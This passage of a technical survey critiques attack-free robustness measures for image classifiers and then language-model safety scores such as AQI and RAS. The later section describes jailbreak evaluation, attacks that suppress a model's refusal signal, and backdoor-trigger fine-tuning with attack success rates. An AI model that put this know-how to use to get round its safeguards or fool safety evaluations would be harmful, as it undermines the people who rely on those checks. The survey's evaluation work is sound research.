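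The paper also contains a corollary called "Certified Robustness". It states that the prediction can't change as long as a disturbance is smaller than

$$\min_{k\neq y}\frac{w_y\cdot\varphi(x)}{\lVert w_y-w_k\rVert}.$$

The corollary assumes that each class's features and weights stay within their own block, so the logits of all other classes are zero (ignoring the constants). The fraction is then the distance from a feature vector to the nearest decision boundary. But the proof perturbs the feature vector, while an attacker changes the image. To get a guarantee for images, we would have to divide this distance by the Lipschitz constant of the feature extractor. CCAR doesn't limit that constant, so the corollary doesn't guarantee any robustness to adversarial examples.

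CCAR's better-organised features can be useful even if they don't stop an attacker. When Samanta and colleagues gave 90% of the CIFAR-100 training images random labels, a linear classifier using the network's features reached 74.2% accuracy with CCAR and 52.7% without.

### Should anyone train on RDI?

Song and colleagues propose building RDI into training but haven't tested the idea. It is attractive because adversarial training has to attack the network repeatedly, while RDI needs only the feature vectors that training already computes.

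RDI avoids one weakness of earlier separation losses because it is a ratio, so a network can't raise it just by enlarging all its features. Otherwise, it rewards what the Max-Mahalanobis center loss rewarded, and training with that loss alone produced a network with 0.0% robust accuracy.

Standard training already pushes networks in this direction. With enough training, neural collapse brings RDI on the training images close to its maximum, yet the networks remain fragile. An RDI term would presumably cause the same collapse sooner, and it isn't clear why that should lead to a different kind of network.

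Training could also raise RDI just by making the network's output steeper. This is probably easier than moving the decision boundary away from the images, because a few late layers can do it without changing how the network processes the image. The steeper output would weaken the gradients, so a quick PGD test might appear to confirm that the training had worked.

Small training batches also make it hard to use the scores in training. A batch of 256 images from 100 classes has two or three images per class, which is too few to estimate the class centres and radii. A training method would have to keep running estimates of the centres or learn them, as Mustafa and colleagues did. It would also have to use true labels or hold the predicted ones fixed, because a predicted label changes in jumps and has no useful gradient.

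Two changes would make class separation more likely to reflect robustness. One is to compute RDI on adversarial examples, as Mao and colleagues did with their separation term, but this requires the attacks that Song and colleagues want to avoid. The other is to limit how much the network can stretch distances. Tsuzuku and colleagues built both the logit margin and the Lipschitz constant into training and raised the certified radius of a small network. RDI could perhaps replace the logit margin in such a method, though it would give no guarantee for individual images.

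Training on RDI would also make it an unreliable measure of robustness. RDI's correlation with robustness was found in networks that weren't trained to raise it. After training on RDI, a high value would mainly show that the training had raised RDI, and it would take AutoAttack or another strong attack to find out whether the network had become more robust. The logit margin may have a related weakness, since the two models with unreliable logit margins both came from methods that enlarge input margins.

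## How do other attack-free measures compare?

Separation scores leave out how strongly a network magnifies a small change to an image. A few of the other attack-free measures include this factor. CLEVER estimates it by sampling, but takes more computation than AutoAttack. GREAT Score takes very little computation and agrees fairly well with RobustBench's ranking, but its claimed guarantee is false. Certified bounds have sound guarantees, but they are usually loose or apply only to specially built models.

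### CLEVER estimates the missing slope

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, start from the bound that divides the logit margin by a Lipschitz constant. They use a separate local constant for each rival class: the steepest slope of the gap between the top logit and the rival's logit, within a ball of radius $R$ around the image. The CLEVER score for one image and one rival class takes five steps:

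1. Draw 1,024 random points from the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the logit gap at each point and keep the largest gradient norm.
3. Repeat this 500 times, which gives 500 maxima.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. This distribution has a finite upper end, which serves as the estimate of the steepest slope.
5. Divide the image's logit gap by this estimate, and cap the result at $R$.

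The score against an attacker who accepts any wrong answer is the smallest result over all rival classes. The fourth step relies on extreme value theory, which shows that if the distribution of a random sample's maximum settles into a stable form as the sample grows, that form belongs to one of three families.

The earlier $\tanh$ networks show CLEVER's advantage over separation scores. When the network became steeper, RDI rose even though no input was farther from the boundary. CLEVER falls instead, provided that the ball includes the boundary and the slope estimate is accurate. The lower value understates robustness, but this is a much safer mistake than overstating it, as RDI does.

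Random sampling easily locates the steep part of a function of one variable, but this is much harder with images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, and in that many dimensions practically all of a ball's volume lies next to its surface. Weng and colleagues set $R$ to 5, so their $\ell_2$ samples lie almost exactly 5 from the image. The C&W attack found adversarial examples for the same networks at average distances of 0.16 to 0.29. CLEVER therefore measures slopes far from the region that matters most to an attacker.

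In most cases, the score was smaller than the changes C&W found, as a lower bound should be. But on Inception-v3, an ImageNet network, it was above C&W's $\ell_2$ result for 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target class. It was also too high on average for 5 of the 33 combinations of network and target class. For an MNIST network with the bounded ReLU defence, the average score was 3.31, but C&W needed an average change of only 2.35.

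The untargeted $\ell_2$ score and C&W's result show mixed agreement on which models are more robust. Their rank correlation, calculated from the published averages, is 0.8 for four CIFAR-10 networks and 0.4 for four MNIST networks, but both figures are weak evidence because they cover so few models.

CLEVER also takes more computation than the attacks it is meant to replace. The full procedure needs 512,000 gradients per image and rival class. That is about a million forward and backward passes, roughly a hundred times AutoAttack's maximum per image. Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 repetitions were usually enough, rather than the full 500, but even 50 take about ten times that maximum. At their measured speed, 50 repetitions on ResNet-50 take about four minutes for one image and one rival class.

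### Goodfellow's staircase

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample puts a rounding step in front of an ordinary, fragile network:

$$h(x)=\frac{\lceil cx\rceil}{c}.$$

With $c=255$, this only rounds each colour value to the precision that ordinary image files already have, so the network is about as fragile as before. But the rounded image is constant except at the jumps, so the gradient is zero at practically every random point. CLEVER therefore returns the highest possible score, as if the network were flat.

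CLEVER isn't strictly meant for a staircase, which has no finite Lipschitz constant, so Goodfellow replaces each jump with a narrow ramp to make the constant finite. If the ramps cover a trillionth of each step, the chance that any of 512,000 sampled images has one of its 3,072 values on a ramp is below 0.2%. He adds that computers round all numbers anyway and that saturated units inside a network can have the same effect, but CLEVER does not detect when this happens.

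Its inventors replied the same year in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), describing CLEVER as a tool for a network's designer, who knows about any rounding step. The designer can use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which applies the step normally in the forward pass but treats it as leaving the image unchanged in the backward pass. They tested this technique on a 121-layer DenseNet with 100 ImageNet images. Rounding colours to 3 bits lowered the average score for the runner-up class from 0.142 to 0.102, and JPEG compression lowered it to 0.115. The technique worked, since neither step made the network look more robust.

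They conclude that it removes Goodfellow's concern, but this is true only if the evaluator can identify the step that hides the gradients, and masking that arises in training has no such step. Gomes tested a published defence trained with a method called Feature Scatter, and its accuracy at 8/255 was 67.5% under PGD but only 39.0% under AutoAttack. BPDA offers no obvious remedy for such a network. Weng and colleagues also point out that CLEVER reads logits, which avoids saturated probabilities, and that random sampling may escape small masked regions, but neither argument covers saturation in earlier layers.

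The same paper adds a second-order score for smooth networks. If $\gamma$ is the logit gap at the image, $b$ the gradient norm there, and $a$ the largest curvature in the ball, the gap can't close within a distance of

$$\frac{-b+\sqrt{b^2+2a\gamma}}{a}.$$

As the curvature approaches zero, this becomes $\gamma/b$, the exact distance for a linear function. The evaluator still has to estimate $a$ by sampling, so the basic weakness remains. On one CIFAR-10 network, the new score was higher than the old one for 82% of images when the target was the runner-up class, but for only 24% with a random target class.

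### GREAT Score measures confidence on generated images

Li, Chen and Ho (2023), in *GREAT Score*, avoid gradients altogether. They have an image generator produce pictures of known classes, pass each picture through the model once, and average

$$\sqrt{\pi/2}\;\max\big\{f_c-\max_{k\neq c}f_k,\;0\big\},$$

where $f_c$ is the model's output for the correct class, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The score is therefore the average gap in confidence between the correct class and its strongest rival, multiplied by 1.25. Misclassified pictures count as zero.

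Li and colleagues present this number as a certified lower bound on the average $\ell_2$ input margin. The two-pixel classifier from the attack example is a counterexample. Its logits of 2.18 and 2.12 correspond to probabilities of 0.515 and 0.485, which give a score of 0.038, higher than the true input margin of 0.017. Multiplying the logits by 10,000 raises the score to 1.25 but does not change the input margin. If a generator always produced this image, the average score would also exceed the average margin.

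The error is in GREAT Score's proof, which uses a theorem about adding Gaussian noise to a function's input and averaging the results. The theorem limits how fast that average can change as the input changes. In GREAT Score the noise goes into the generator, so the theorem limits the effect of changing the generator's input, but an attacker changes the finished image.

The paper also has a theorem on how many images are needed to estimate the score. For the 500 that Li and colleagues used, it guarantees the score only to within about ±0.8 at 95% confidence. That margin is larger than any difference between their CIFAR-10 models, whose scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.58. The actual sampling error is much smaller, below about 0.03.

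Even without a guarantee, the score could be a useful indicator. Li and colleagues compared it with RobustBench's ranking of 17 CIFAR-10 models at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5:

| Measure | Rank correlation with RobustBench |
|---|---|
| GREAT Score | 0.66 |
| GREAT Score, calibrated | 0.90 |
| AutoAttack on the generated images | 0.73 |

The first figure seems to come from real images. The correlation calculated from the published scores is 0.62 for generated images and 0.66 for 500 ordinary test images, so the generator doesn't improve the ranking. It may still help when real images are private.

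Calibration requires an attack. Li and colleagues ran C&W on the generated images, then chose the scaling constant for the outputs that made the scores agree best with the attack's results. They also chose among four ways of turning logits into outputs between 0 and 1. After calibration, the best correlation with RobustBench was −0.50 for one of these and 0.90 for the one they adopted, so the correlation for new models is probably lower than 0.90.

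The negative correlation hints at a more basic problem. Standard models are often very confident, so one that outputs ordinary probabilities could score close to the maximum of 1.25. Li and colleagues left out models with zero robust accuracy, so they couldn't have seen this in their test.

On the same 500 images, the published times for computing the score are 450 to 1,800 times shorter than AutoAttack's. The score also works on models that return only their predictions. Li and colleagues used it on six commercial services that classify faces by gender, and all six scored lower on generated faces with glasses. For one service, they confirmed this difference with Square Attack.

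### SynBench rates a network before it has a task

Many developers start from a pretrained network and add their own last layer. Ko, Mohapatra and colleagues (2022), in *SynBench*, want to rate such a network before anyone has chosen classes for it. They create two artificial classes of random inputs, centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with the same Gaussian spread around each centre. For this data, the best possible classifier is linear, so they can calculate how accuracy relates to margins. If the classifier's accuracy is $a$, the average distance from correctly classified inputs to the boundary, divided by the distance from a class centre to the boundary, is

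$$1+\frac{e^{-(\Phi^{-1}(a))^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}\;a\,\Phi^{-1}(a)},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. At 90% accuracy, the ratio is 1.15.

Ko and colleagues then pass the inputs through the network, treat the resulting feature vectors as Gaussian too, and calculate the same kind of curve for them. The score is the area under the features' curve divided by the area under the reference curve. A higher score should mean the network has preserved more of the original relationship between accuracy and margins.

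The formula is exact for the artificial inputs but guarantees nothing about the network. The second curve uses margins in feature space, divided by the separation of the classes there, so SynBench leaves out the same factor as RDI. Random inputs may also be a poor guide to how the network treats photographs.

Ko and colleagues report that the score matches the accuracy and robustness of several vision transformers after training a new last layer. In one example, a network's score rose after further training on ImageNet, and so did its accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-10-C, a version with blur, noise and similar damage. No attacker chooses this damage, so this example provides little evidence about adversarial robustness.

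### Proxies for architectures that nobody has trained

Zero-cost proxies speed up architecture search by rating each network design from its random starting weights, without training it. Researchers developed them to predict clean accuracy, and *An Evaluation of Zero-Cost Proxies* (2023) found that some can also help predict robustness.

Feng, Ou and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Cost Proxy for Adversarial Robustness Evaluation*, designed one specifically for robustness. In simplified notation, it is

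$$-\,e^{\,t\bar\kappa}\;\frac{\lVert\nabla_x L(x+hz)-\nabla_x L(x)\rVert}{h},$$

where a value closer to zero should mean a more robust design. The fraction measures how quickly the loss gradient changes when the image moves a short distance $h$ in direction $z$, the direction of an FGSM step. The quantity $\bar\kappa$ is an average over pairs of images, which measures how similarly changes to the weights affect the network's output for both. The constant $t$ stands for training time.

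Feng and colleagues derive the formula from an upper bound on a trained network's loss on adversarial examples. Computing this bound would require adversarial examples, so they replace both of its parts. One replacement is the curvature of the loss, which should approximate the adversarial loss if the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature. They cite a match between these two directions of 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 after it, where 1 is perfect, but they compute the proxy on untrained networks.

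The other replacement is less convincing. The bound contains the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix computed on adversarial examples. Feng and colleagues use the clean version with the opposite sign, because they observed that it falls as robust accuracy rises. They then estimate this eigenvalue by averaging all entries of the matrix, which can give the opposite order. For two images, the matrices

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}1&0.9\\0.9&1\end{pmatrix}$$

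have smallest eigenvalues of 1 and 0.1, but averages of 0.5 and 0.95. The final formula is therefore a heuristic that was inspired by a bound.

The measure may still be a useful heuristic. Feng and colleagues sampled 1,000 designs, adversarially trained only the best-scoring one, and measured 49.97% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. The search took 0.017 GPU-days, or about 24 minutes. Among searches for robust designs that train their candidates, the fastest took 0.4 GPU-days. But the gain in robustness was small. PDARTS, a design found by searching for clean accuracy alone, reached 48.52% after the same kind of training.

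Feng and colleagues also report that their proxy correlated more strongly with robustness than the other zero-cost proxies they compared. They warn that one of their test collections, which contains only standard models, is informative only for weak attacks, so they built a second collection from adversarially trained networks. The evidence for ROBY and RDI is also informative only for weak attacks. *TRNAS* describes another search of this kind, which uses a proxy called R-Score.

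A zero-cost proxy can't replace testing the trained model, because it gives a design the same score whether the model is later trained normally or adversarially. That choice can change robust accuracy from 0% to about 50%.

### Class prototypes instead of test images

In *Fantastic DNN Classifiers and How to Identify them without Data*, Dean and Sarkar (2023) rate a trained model without any images. For each class, they start from random pixels and adjust them by gradient descent until the model confidently assigns them to that class. They call the result a prototype and compute two metrics from its feature vector.

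The first, $\mathcal M_g$, is 1 minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of prototypes, so it measures separation between classes but ignores the spread within them. The average includes each prototype's similarity with itself, which is always 1, so the metric can't exceed 0.9 for ten classes or 0.995 for 200. A Tiny-ImageNet model with 53% clean accuracy scored 0.845, higher than the 0.829 of a CIFAR-10 model with 94% accuracy.

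Computing the second metric, $\mathcal M_{adv}$, requires an attack. DeepFool searches for a small change that makes the model misclassify each prototype, and the metric is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the features before and after the change. Dean and Sarkar chose this over the size of the change to the image because it stays between 0 and 1, but that size measures robustness directly. A network that magnifies small changes more strongly could score better while being easier to attack.

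Their evidence mainly concerns clean accuracy. They trained a ResNet-18 for 700 epochs while gradually adding training data. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose from 55.6% to 72.3% and $\mathcal M_g$ from 0.707 to 0.811. Training time and the amount of data increased together, so either could explain the trend.

### What a certificate adds

Interval bound propagation, like the Lipschitz bound, gives a proven minimum for the input margin. It replaces each pixel value with the range of values an attacker could give it, then calculates the range of possible outputs at every layer.

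The two-pixel classifier shows why such bounds can be loose. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.01, the first pixel can lie between 0.59 and 0.61 and the second between 0.37 and 0.39. Logit A is then between 2.14 and 2.22, and logit B between 2.07 and 2.17. The ranges overlap, so the method can't certify the image, although its true input margin is 0.012. No attacker can reach the lowest A and the highest B at once, because they require opposite changes to the first pixel. The method can certify this image only for budgets up to 0.0067. In a deep network, similar errors can build up from layer to layer, unless training has kept the ranges small.

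Exact verification avoids this looseness, but Weng and colleagues noted in 2018 that checking one input could take hours on a network with only a few hundred neurons.

Randomised smoothing works on much larger networks. The model classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that if a noisy copy gets this answer with probability at least $p$, the answer can't change within an $\ell_2$ distance of $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. With $\sigma=0.25$, about 300 copies that all get the same answer can certify the usual budget of 0.5 with 99.9% confidence, which takes far fewer passes than AutoAttack. However, the certificate covers only the smoothed model, not an ordinary network, and everyone who uses the smoothed model has to classify many copies of each image.

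### Training-time canaries

*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, November 2026) instead tests how a defence behaves on unusually vulnerable images. The method selects training images that look easy to attack and relabels each one as the incorrect class with the highest logit. The defended model is then trained on data that includes these relabelled images, called canaries. Once the model has learned the wrong labels, the method uses 20 steps of targeted PGD to try to perturb the canaries, within the perturbation budget, so that the model predicts their original labels.

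For an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with 1% canaries, PGD succeeded on 91.10% of the canaries that the model had learned. The ordinary attack success rate, on images that the model had classified correctly before the attack, was 36.82%. Part of this gap is expected because PGD pushes a canary towards its true class, which the rest of the training data supports, whereas an ordinary attack pushes an image away from its true class. The audit therefore exposes weak spots that aren't visible in an average, but its success rate doesn't estimate how often attacks on ordinary images would succeed.

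The audit needs both an attack and a new training run, so it can't replace PGD for someone who wants to save computation. One part of it is attack-free, though. To choose the canaries, Jung and Szyller compute

$$m(x)-\epsilon\,\lVert\nabla_x m(x)\rVert_1,$$

where $m$ is the gap between the logits of the correct class and its strongest rival. This estimates the smallest gap that an $\ell_\infty$ attacker could reach, assuming the gap changes at a constant rate. For the two-pixel classifier it is exact: 0.01 at a budget of 0.01, where the image is robust, and −0.015 at a budget of 0.015, where it isn't. The calculation takes one forward and one backward pass per image and includes both the perturbation budget and the local slope, which separation scores ignore. Masked gradients would still mislead it, because a vanishing gradient makes the gap look safe.

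### The measures side by side

| Measure | What it needs | What it returns | Guarantee | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROBY, RDI | Test images; features or logits | One score per model | None | Ignores how strongly the network magnifies changes |
| CLEVER | Images and gradients | Estimated lower bound on each image's input margin | None, because it only estimates the bound | Masked gradients inflate it |
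| GREAT Score | Image generator and output probabilities | One score per model | Claimed, but false | Can reward confidence without robustness |
| SynBench | Random inputs and a pretrained network's features | One score per network | Only for the artificial reference data | Measures margins in feature space |
| Zero-cost proxies (Feng and colleagues) | A network design, a few images and gradients | A ranking of designs | None | Can't distinguish standard from adversarial training |
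| $\mathcal M_g$ | Model weights and gradients | One score per model | None | Measures separation without spread |
| $\mathcal M_{adv}$ | Model weights, gradients and an attack | One score per model | None | Discards the size of the change to the image |
| Interval bounds | Images and model weights | Proven minimum for each image's input margin | Yes | Often too loose to be useful |
| Randomised smoothing | Predictions on many noisy copies of each image | Certified $\ell_2$ distance for each image | Yes, at a stated confidence | Covers only the smoothed model |
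| Jung and Szyller's selection score | Labelled images and gradients | Estimated worst logit gap for each image | None | Masked gradients and curvature mislead it |
| Training-time canaries | Training data, retraining and an attack | Share of canaries whose original label PGD restores | None | Doesn't estimate the failure rate on ordinary images |

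## Do separation scores work for language models?

Researchers have also applied separation scores to language models, where an attacker tries to talk a model into answering a harmful request. The main example is the Alignment Quality Index (AQI) from 2025, but there is little evidence that it predicts how well a model resists such attempts. Its original evaluation mostly compared it with ratings of the models' answers, and model size explains the only attack success rates in that evaluation almost as well as AQI does. A related score from 2026 did better in a test on 18 models, but that test used plain harmful requests, with no attempt to talk the models into answering.

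### What changes when the input is text

For language models, the classes are safe and unsafe texts, either prompts alone or prompts with responses. The feature vectors are hidden activations, the numbers that a layer computes for a piece of text. The resource-intensive test that separation scores would replace is adversarial prompting, often called jailbreaking. Evaluators disguise harmful requests in many ways, collect the model's responses, and usually have another model judge whether those responses comply.

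Text has no natural perturbation budget, because an attacker may rewrite the whole prompt. A separation score therefore has no obvious input margin to track.

The classes are also less closely tied to the model's decisions in a language model than in an image classifier. ROBY and RDI group images by the model's predictions. With a language model, the evaluator decides which texts are unsafe, and the model's refusals may depend on something else.

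### How AQI is computed

Borah, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Quality Index (AQI)*, first pool the activations $h_l$ from all layers into one vector per text:

$$\tilde h=\sum_l \alpha_l h_l,\qquad \alpha_l\ge 0,\qquad \sum_l\alpha_l=1 .$$

The method leaves the model unchanged and trains only the weights $\alpha_l$, one per layer, to separate safe texts from unsafe ones. Having so few weights limits overfitting, but training still favours the layers where the two kinds of text differ most, whatever causes the difference.

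They then compute two clustering indices. Let $n$ be the number of texts, $D$ the distance between the two class centres, and $W$ the sum of squared distances from the texts to their class centres. $B$ is the sum, over all texts, of the squared distance from the text's class centre to the common centre. The Xie-Beni index (XBI) and the Calinski-Harabasz index (CHI) are

$$XBI=\frac{W}{nD^2},\qquad CHI=\frac{B}{W}\,(n-2),$$

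and the score is

$$AQI=\frac{\lambda}{XBI}+(1-\lambda)\,CHI,$$

with $\lambda=0.5$ by default. (The abstract also mentions the Davies-Bouldin index, but the formula doesn't use it.)

CHI and XBI contain the same information when there are two classes of equal size, as in Borah and colleagues' dataset. $B$ is then $nD^2/4$, so $CHI=(n-2)/(4\,XBI)$. XBI therefore can't catch local overlap that CHI misses, although Borah and colleagues combine the indices because they expect it to. Changing $\lambda$ can't change how models rank, either. AQI also depends on the number of texts. It is about $125/XBI$ for 1,000 texts and $250/XBI$ for 2,000.

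AQI is closely related to RDI. If all texts lie about equally far from their class centres, and the classes are reasonably well separated, RDI is $1-2\sqrt{XBI}$. The two scores would then rank models in the same order.

The published AQI values lie between 0 and 1, so they can't come directly from this formula. An appendix gives another one,

$$\left(\frac{CHI}{CHI_{max}}\right)^{\lambda}\left(e^{-XBI}\right)^{1-\lambda},$$

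where $CHI_{max}$ comes from a reference set. The AQI values in a table on batch sizes fit this version well if $CHI_{max}$ is about 39. But the indices in that table don't fit their own definitions. For 128 texts in two equal classes, an XBI of 0.097 implies a CHI of about 325, and the table gives 18.2. Another appendix defines XBI differently, using the smallest distance between a safe and an unsafe text, so that a higher value would be better. Anyone who wants to reproduce the results would have to work from the released code.

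### What Borah and colleagues tested

The main test used versions of Llama-2-Chat-7B, an open model from Meta, and 500 pairs of safe and unsafe texts. Borah and colleagues compared AQI with two ratings of the models' answers, both produced by language models acting as judges. One was G-Eval, in which GPT-4 rates how helpful, honest and harmless the answers are.

| Model | AQI | G-Eval | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
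| Trained directly on preferences between answers | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Fine-tuned without safety data | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| First model again, with adversarial prompts | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

AQI and G-Eval rank the models in the same order, but the table contains only three. The last row shows that AQI falls when the prompts are adversarial, but it doesn't show that AQI on ordinary prompts can predict which model will resist an attack. The conference version, *Beyond Refusals* (Borah, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), uses the same definition and four-row comparison.

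Borah and colleagues put more weight on cases where AQI and the ratings disagree. After further fine-tuning on ordinary conversations, one model's G-Eval score fell only from 0.83 to 0.82, while its AQI fell from 0.85 to 0.68. They interpret this as an early warning, which is plausible because fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards. However, they don't show that this model became easier to attack.

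In another case, they made the model's choice of words more random. G-Eval fell from 0.82 to 0.42, while AQI fell only from 0.84 to 0.81, which they count as an advantage of AQI. But if the added randomness made the answers less safe, a safety score should also have fallen noticeably.

The paper reports attack success rates (ASR) for eight models fine-tuned on noisy data with planted triggers, from TinyLLaMA (1.1 billion parameters, AQI 0.25, ASR 90.3%) to LLaMA-65B (AQI 0.75, ASR 42.5%). It doesn't say whether the ASR includes prompts that the model would have answered without the trigger. AQI ranks all eight models correctly by ASR, but ranking them by number of parameters does almost as well, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Planted triggers are also a different threat from adversarial prompts. The text that introduces these figures contains a stray piece of ChatGPT's citation code, so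 it may not have been checked carefully.

Another experiment compares nine models on 200 clean prompts and 200 jailbreak versions. On the jailbreak versions, AQI ranges from 0.34 to 0.73, with larger models generally doing better. On the clean prompts, it is 0.91 for all nine, so an evaluator using only those prompts could not have told which models were more robust. It is also odd that such different models tie to two decimal places, especially since they score between 0.58 and 0.81 on the paper's main dataset.

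### Quiz questions are easy to tell from threats

That dataset, LITMUS, has 5,000 safe and 5,000 unsafe one-line prompts. The safe ones come mostly from a collection of exam questions; typical ones are which planet is called the Red Planet and who discovered penicillin. The unsafe ones are requests for things like hate speech or help with violence. The two groups differ in topic, tone and form, so a model could separate them well without any safety training.

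A harder test would compare unsafe prompts with safe ones that resemble them, such as a request for help with a burglary and a question about how locks work. Two studies suggest that the choice of safe prompts matters a great deal. Both measure entropy, which is how spread out a probability distribution is, at each layer of the model.

*What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) separated harmful prompts well from routine requests to an assistant, but less well from the harmless prompts in JailbreakBench, which are closer to the harmful ones in topic and wording. *TERM* (2026) compared harmful and safe prompts in ten models. For one set of harmful prompts, separation was near or below chance over long stretches of layers when the safe prompts were harmless instructions instead of school maths problems. Neither study computed AQI, but distances between activations could easily have the same problem.

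Borah and colleagues found that the type of prompt alone could shift AQI by up to 0.12, more than the 0.07 difference between the top two models in their main test. They recommend mixing several types of prompt and warn that AQI values aren't comparable between model families without calibration.

### Representing harm and acting on it

Even with well-matched prompts, separation might show only that a model represents harmful and harmless requests differently. To resist an attack, the model also has to refuse the harmful ones.

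Suppose a model's activations have two entries. The first averages 10 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones, and each prompt is a distance of 1 from its class average. The second is 0.1 for harmful prompts and −0.1 for harmless ones, and the model refuses whenever this entry is positive. The classes are well separated, with an RDI of about 0.8, higher than for any image model Song and colleagues tested. But to stop the model from refusing a harmful prompt, an attacker only has to find a wording that lowers the second entry by slightly more than 0.1.

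Something similar seems to happen in real models. *HARC* (2026) found that harmfulness and refusal are separable signals in a model's activations. One kind of successful attack suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact. Another suppressed both while the model read the prompt, so the attacked prompts looked much like harmless ones. An evaluator could not have predicted either attack from good separation on ordinary prompts.

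*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) also found internal signs of harm that persisted when attacks succeeded. Such signs are useful for detection. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) trained a small classifier on final-layer activations and used it as a guardrail, which substantially raised refusal rates on malicious prompts that had got past the model's own safeguards. The activations must have contained information about the harm that had not led the model to refuse. This is a problem for separation scores, because the same information could produce a high score in a model that is easy to attack.

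In *INSEP*, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence from Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model. They trained it to bring the activations for harmful and harmless prompts closer together while keeping its usual refusals. At the layer they examined, the squared distance between the class centres fell from 5.06 to 0.05, and the two classes became practically indistinguishable along the line between the centres. But along another direction, a randomly chosen harmful prompt still ranked above a randomly chosen harmless one 99.9% of the time.

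This other direction already separated the prompts at the original model's first layer, before any processing related to refusal. Brugere and colleagues conclude that it tracks what the prompt is about rather than the decision to refuse. In the original model, too, it separated the classes slightly better than the line between the centres but had less influence on refusals. Activations can therefore be almost perfectly separable along a direction that isn't the main one determining whether the model refuses.

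The result raises another problem for AQI, because a score based on the distance between class centres would probably have collapsed at this layer, even though the training was designed to preserve refusals. A score based on the best linear separator would have stayed nearly perfect. Brugere and colleagues computed neither AQI nor RDI, and the measurements come from one small model, but they show that a model can have either strong separation or reliable refusal without the other.

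*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in LMs* (Agarwal, 2025) also scores what models represent, probing 16 language models without using labels. In some layers, the probe classified harmful and safe responses the same way, while in others it separated them accurately. These differences could help locate where a model represents harm, but a model that represents harm clearly may still comply with harmful requests.

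### A score tied to refusal

*RAS* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a proper test. Its Refusal Alignment Score starts from a safety-trained reference model and takes the direction from the average activation for safe prompts to the average for unsafe ones. It then uses cosine similarity to measure how closely a related model's activations on harmful prompts point in that direction, giving equal weight to direct requests and requests with adversarial framing. This isn't strictly a separation score, because it doesn't measure how far apart the classes are in the model under test.

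Huang and colleagues adjust the drop in similarity relative to the reference using calibration models whose attack success rates are already known. If the adjusted drop is $d$, the score is

$$RAS=\frac{100}{1+e^{5(d-0.75)}} .$$

RAS was tested on 18 further models, six each from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. It had a rank correlation of 0.85 with resistance, defined as 100% minus the attack success rate, and put 127 of 153 pairs of models in the right order. Within families, the rank correlation was 0.94 for Llama and Qwen and 0.77 for Gemma. With only six Gemma models, the 95% confidence interval for the Gemma correlation runs from 0 to 1.

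This is better evidence than there is for AQI, but the name "attack success" overstates what the reference measure covers. It is the share of all harmful requests that a model answered, and the requests came from a standard collection, with no attacker adapting them to the model. The test therefore shows that RAS can find models that have largely stopped refusing. It doesn't establish whether RAS can do the harder task of predicting which of two models that refuse direct requests will hold out longer against adversarial prompts.

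The score is also wrong for some individual models. Among the calibration models, one "uncensored" Llama variant had a positive similarity of 0.064 on direct harmful requests, yet it answered 94% of the requests in the behavioural test. A Gemma variant had a lower similarity than its reference model but answered only 8% of requests, while the reference answered 23%. Every reference model scores 97.7 because its drop is zero by definition, so the score can't reflect how safe the reference itself is. The Gemma reference gets 97.7 even though it answered 23% of the harmful requests.

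RAS saves computation mainly when an evaluator checks many related models. For a single Llama model, RAS took 545 seconds including setup, compared with 572 seconds for generating and judging responses. For five models, it was 3.2 times faster with Llama and 80.5 times faster with Gemma. These times exclude the behavioural tests on the reference and calibration models, and the manual choice of layers.

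For language models, nobody appears to have published an independent test of AQI or RAS, or compared either score with a strong attack adapted to each model. The evidence for image classifiers is stronger because it comes from real attacks, though weak ones, and because a second team tested ROBY.

Researchers could run a better test using public benchmarks such as HarmBench and JailbreakBench. They could score many models of similar size on ordinary prompts, then attack each one in several ways. They should also check whether the score predicts the attack results better than the model's refusal rate on plain harmful requests does. The refusal rate is the natural counterpart of clean accuracy, and measuring it takes only one short response per request.
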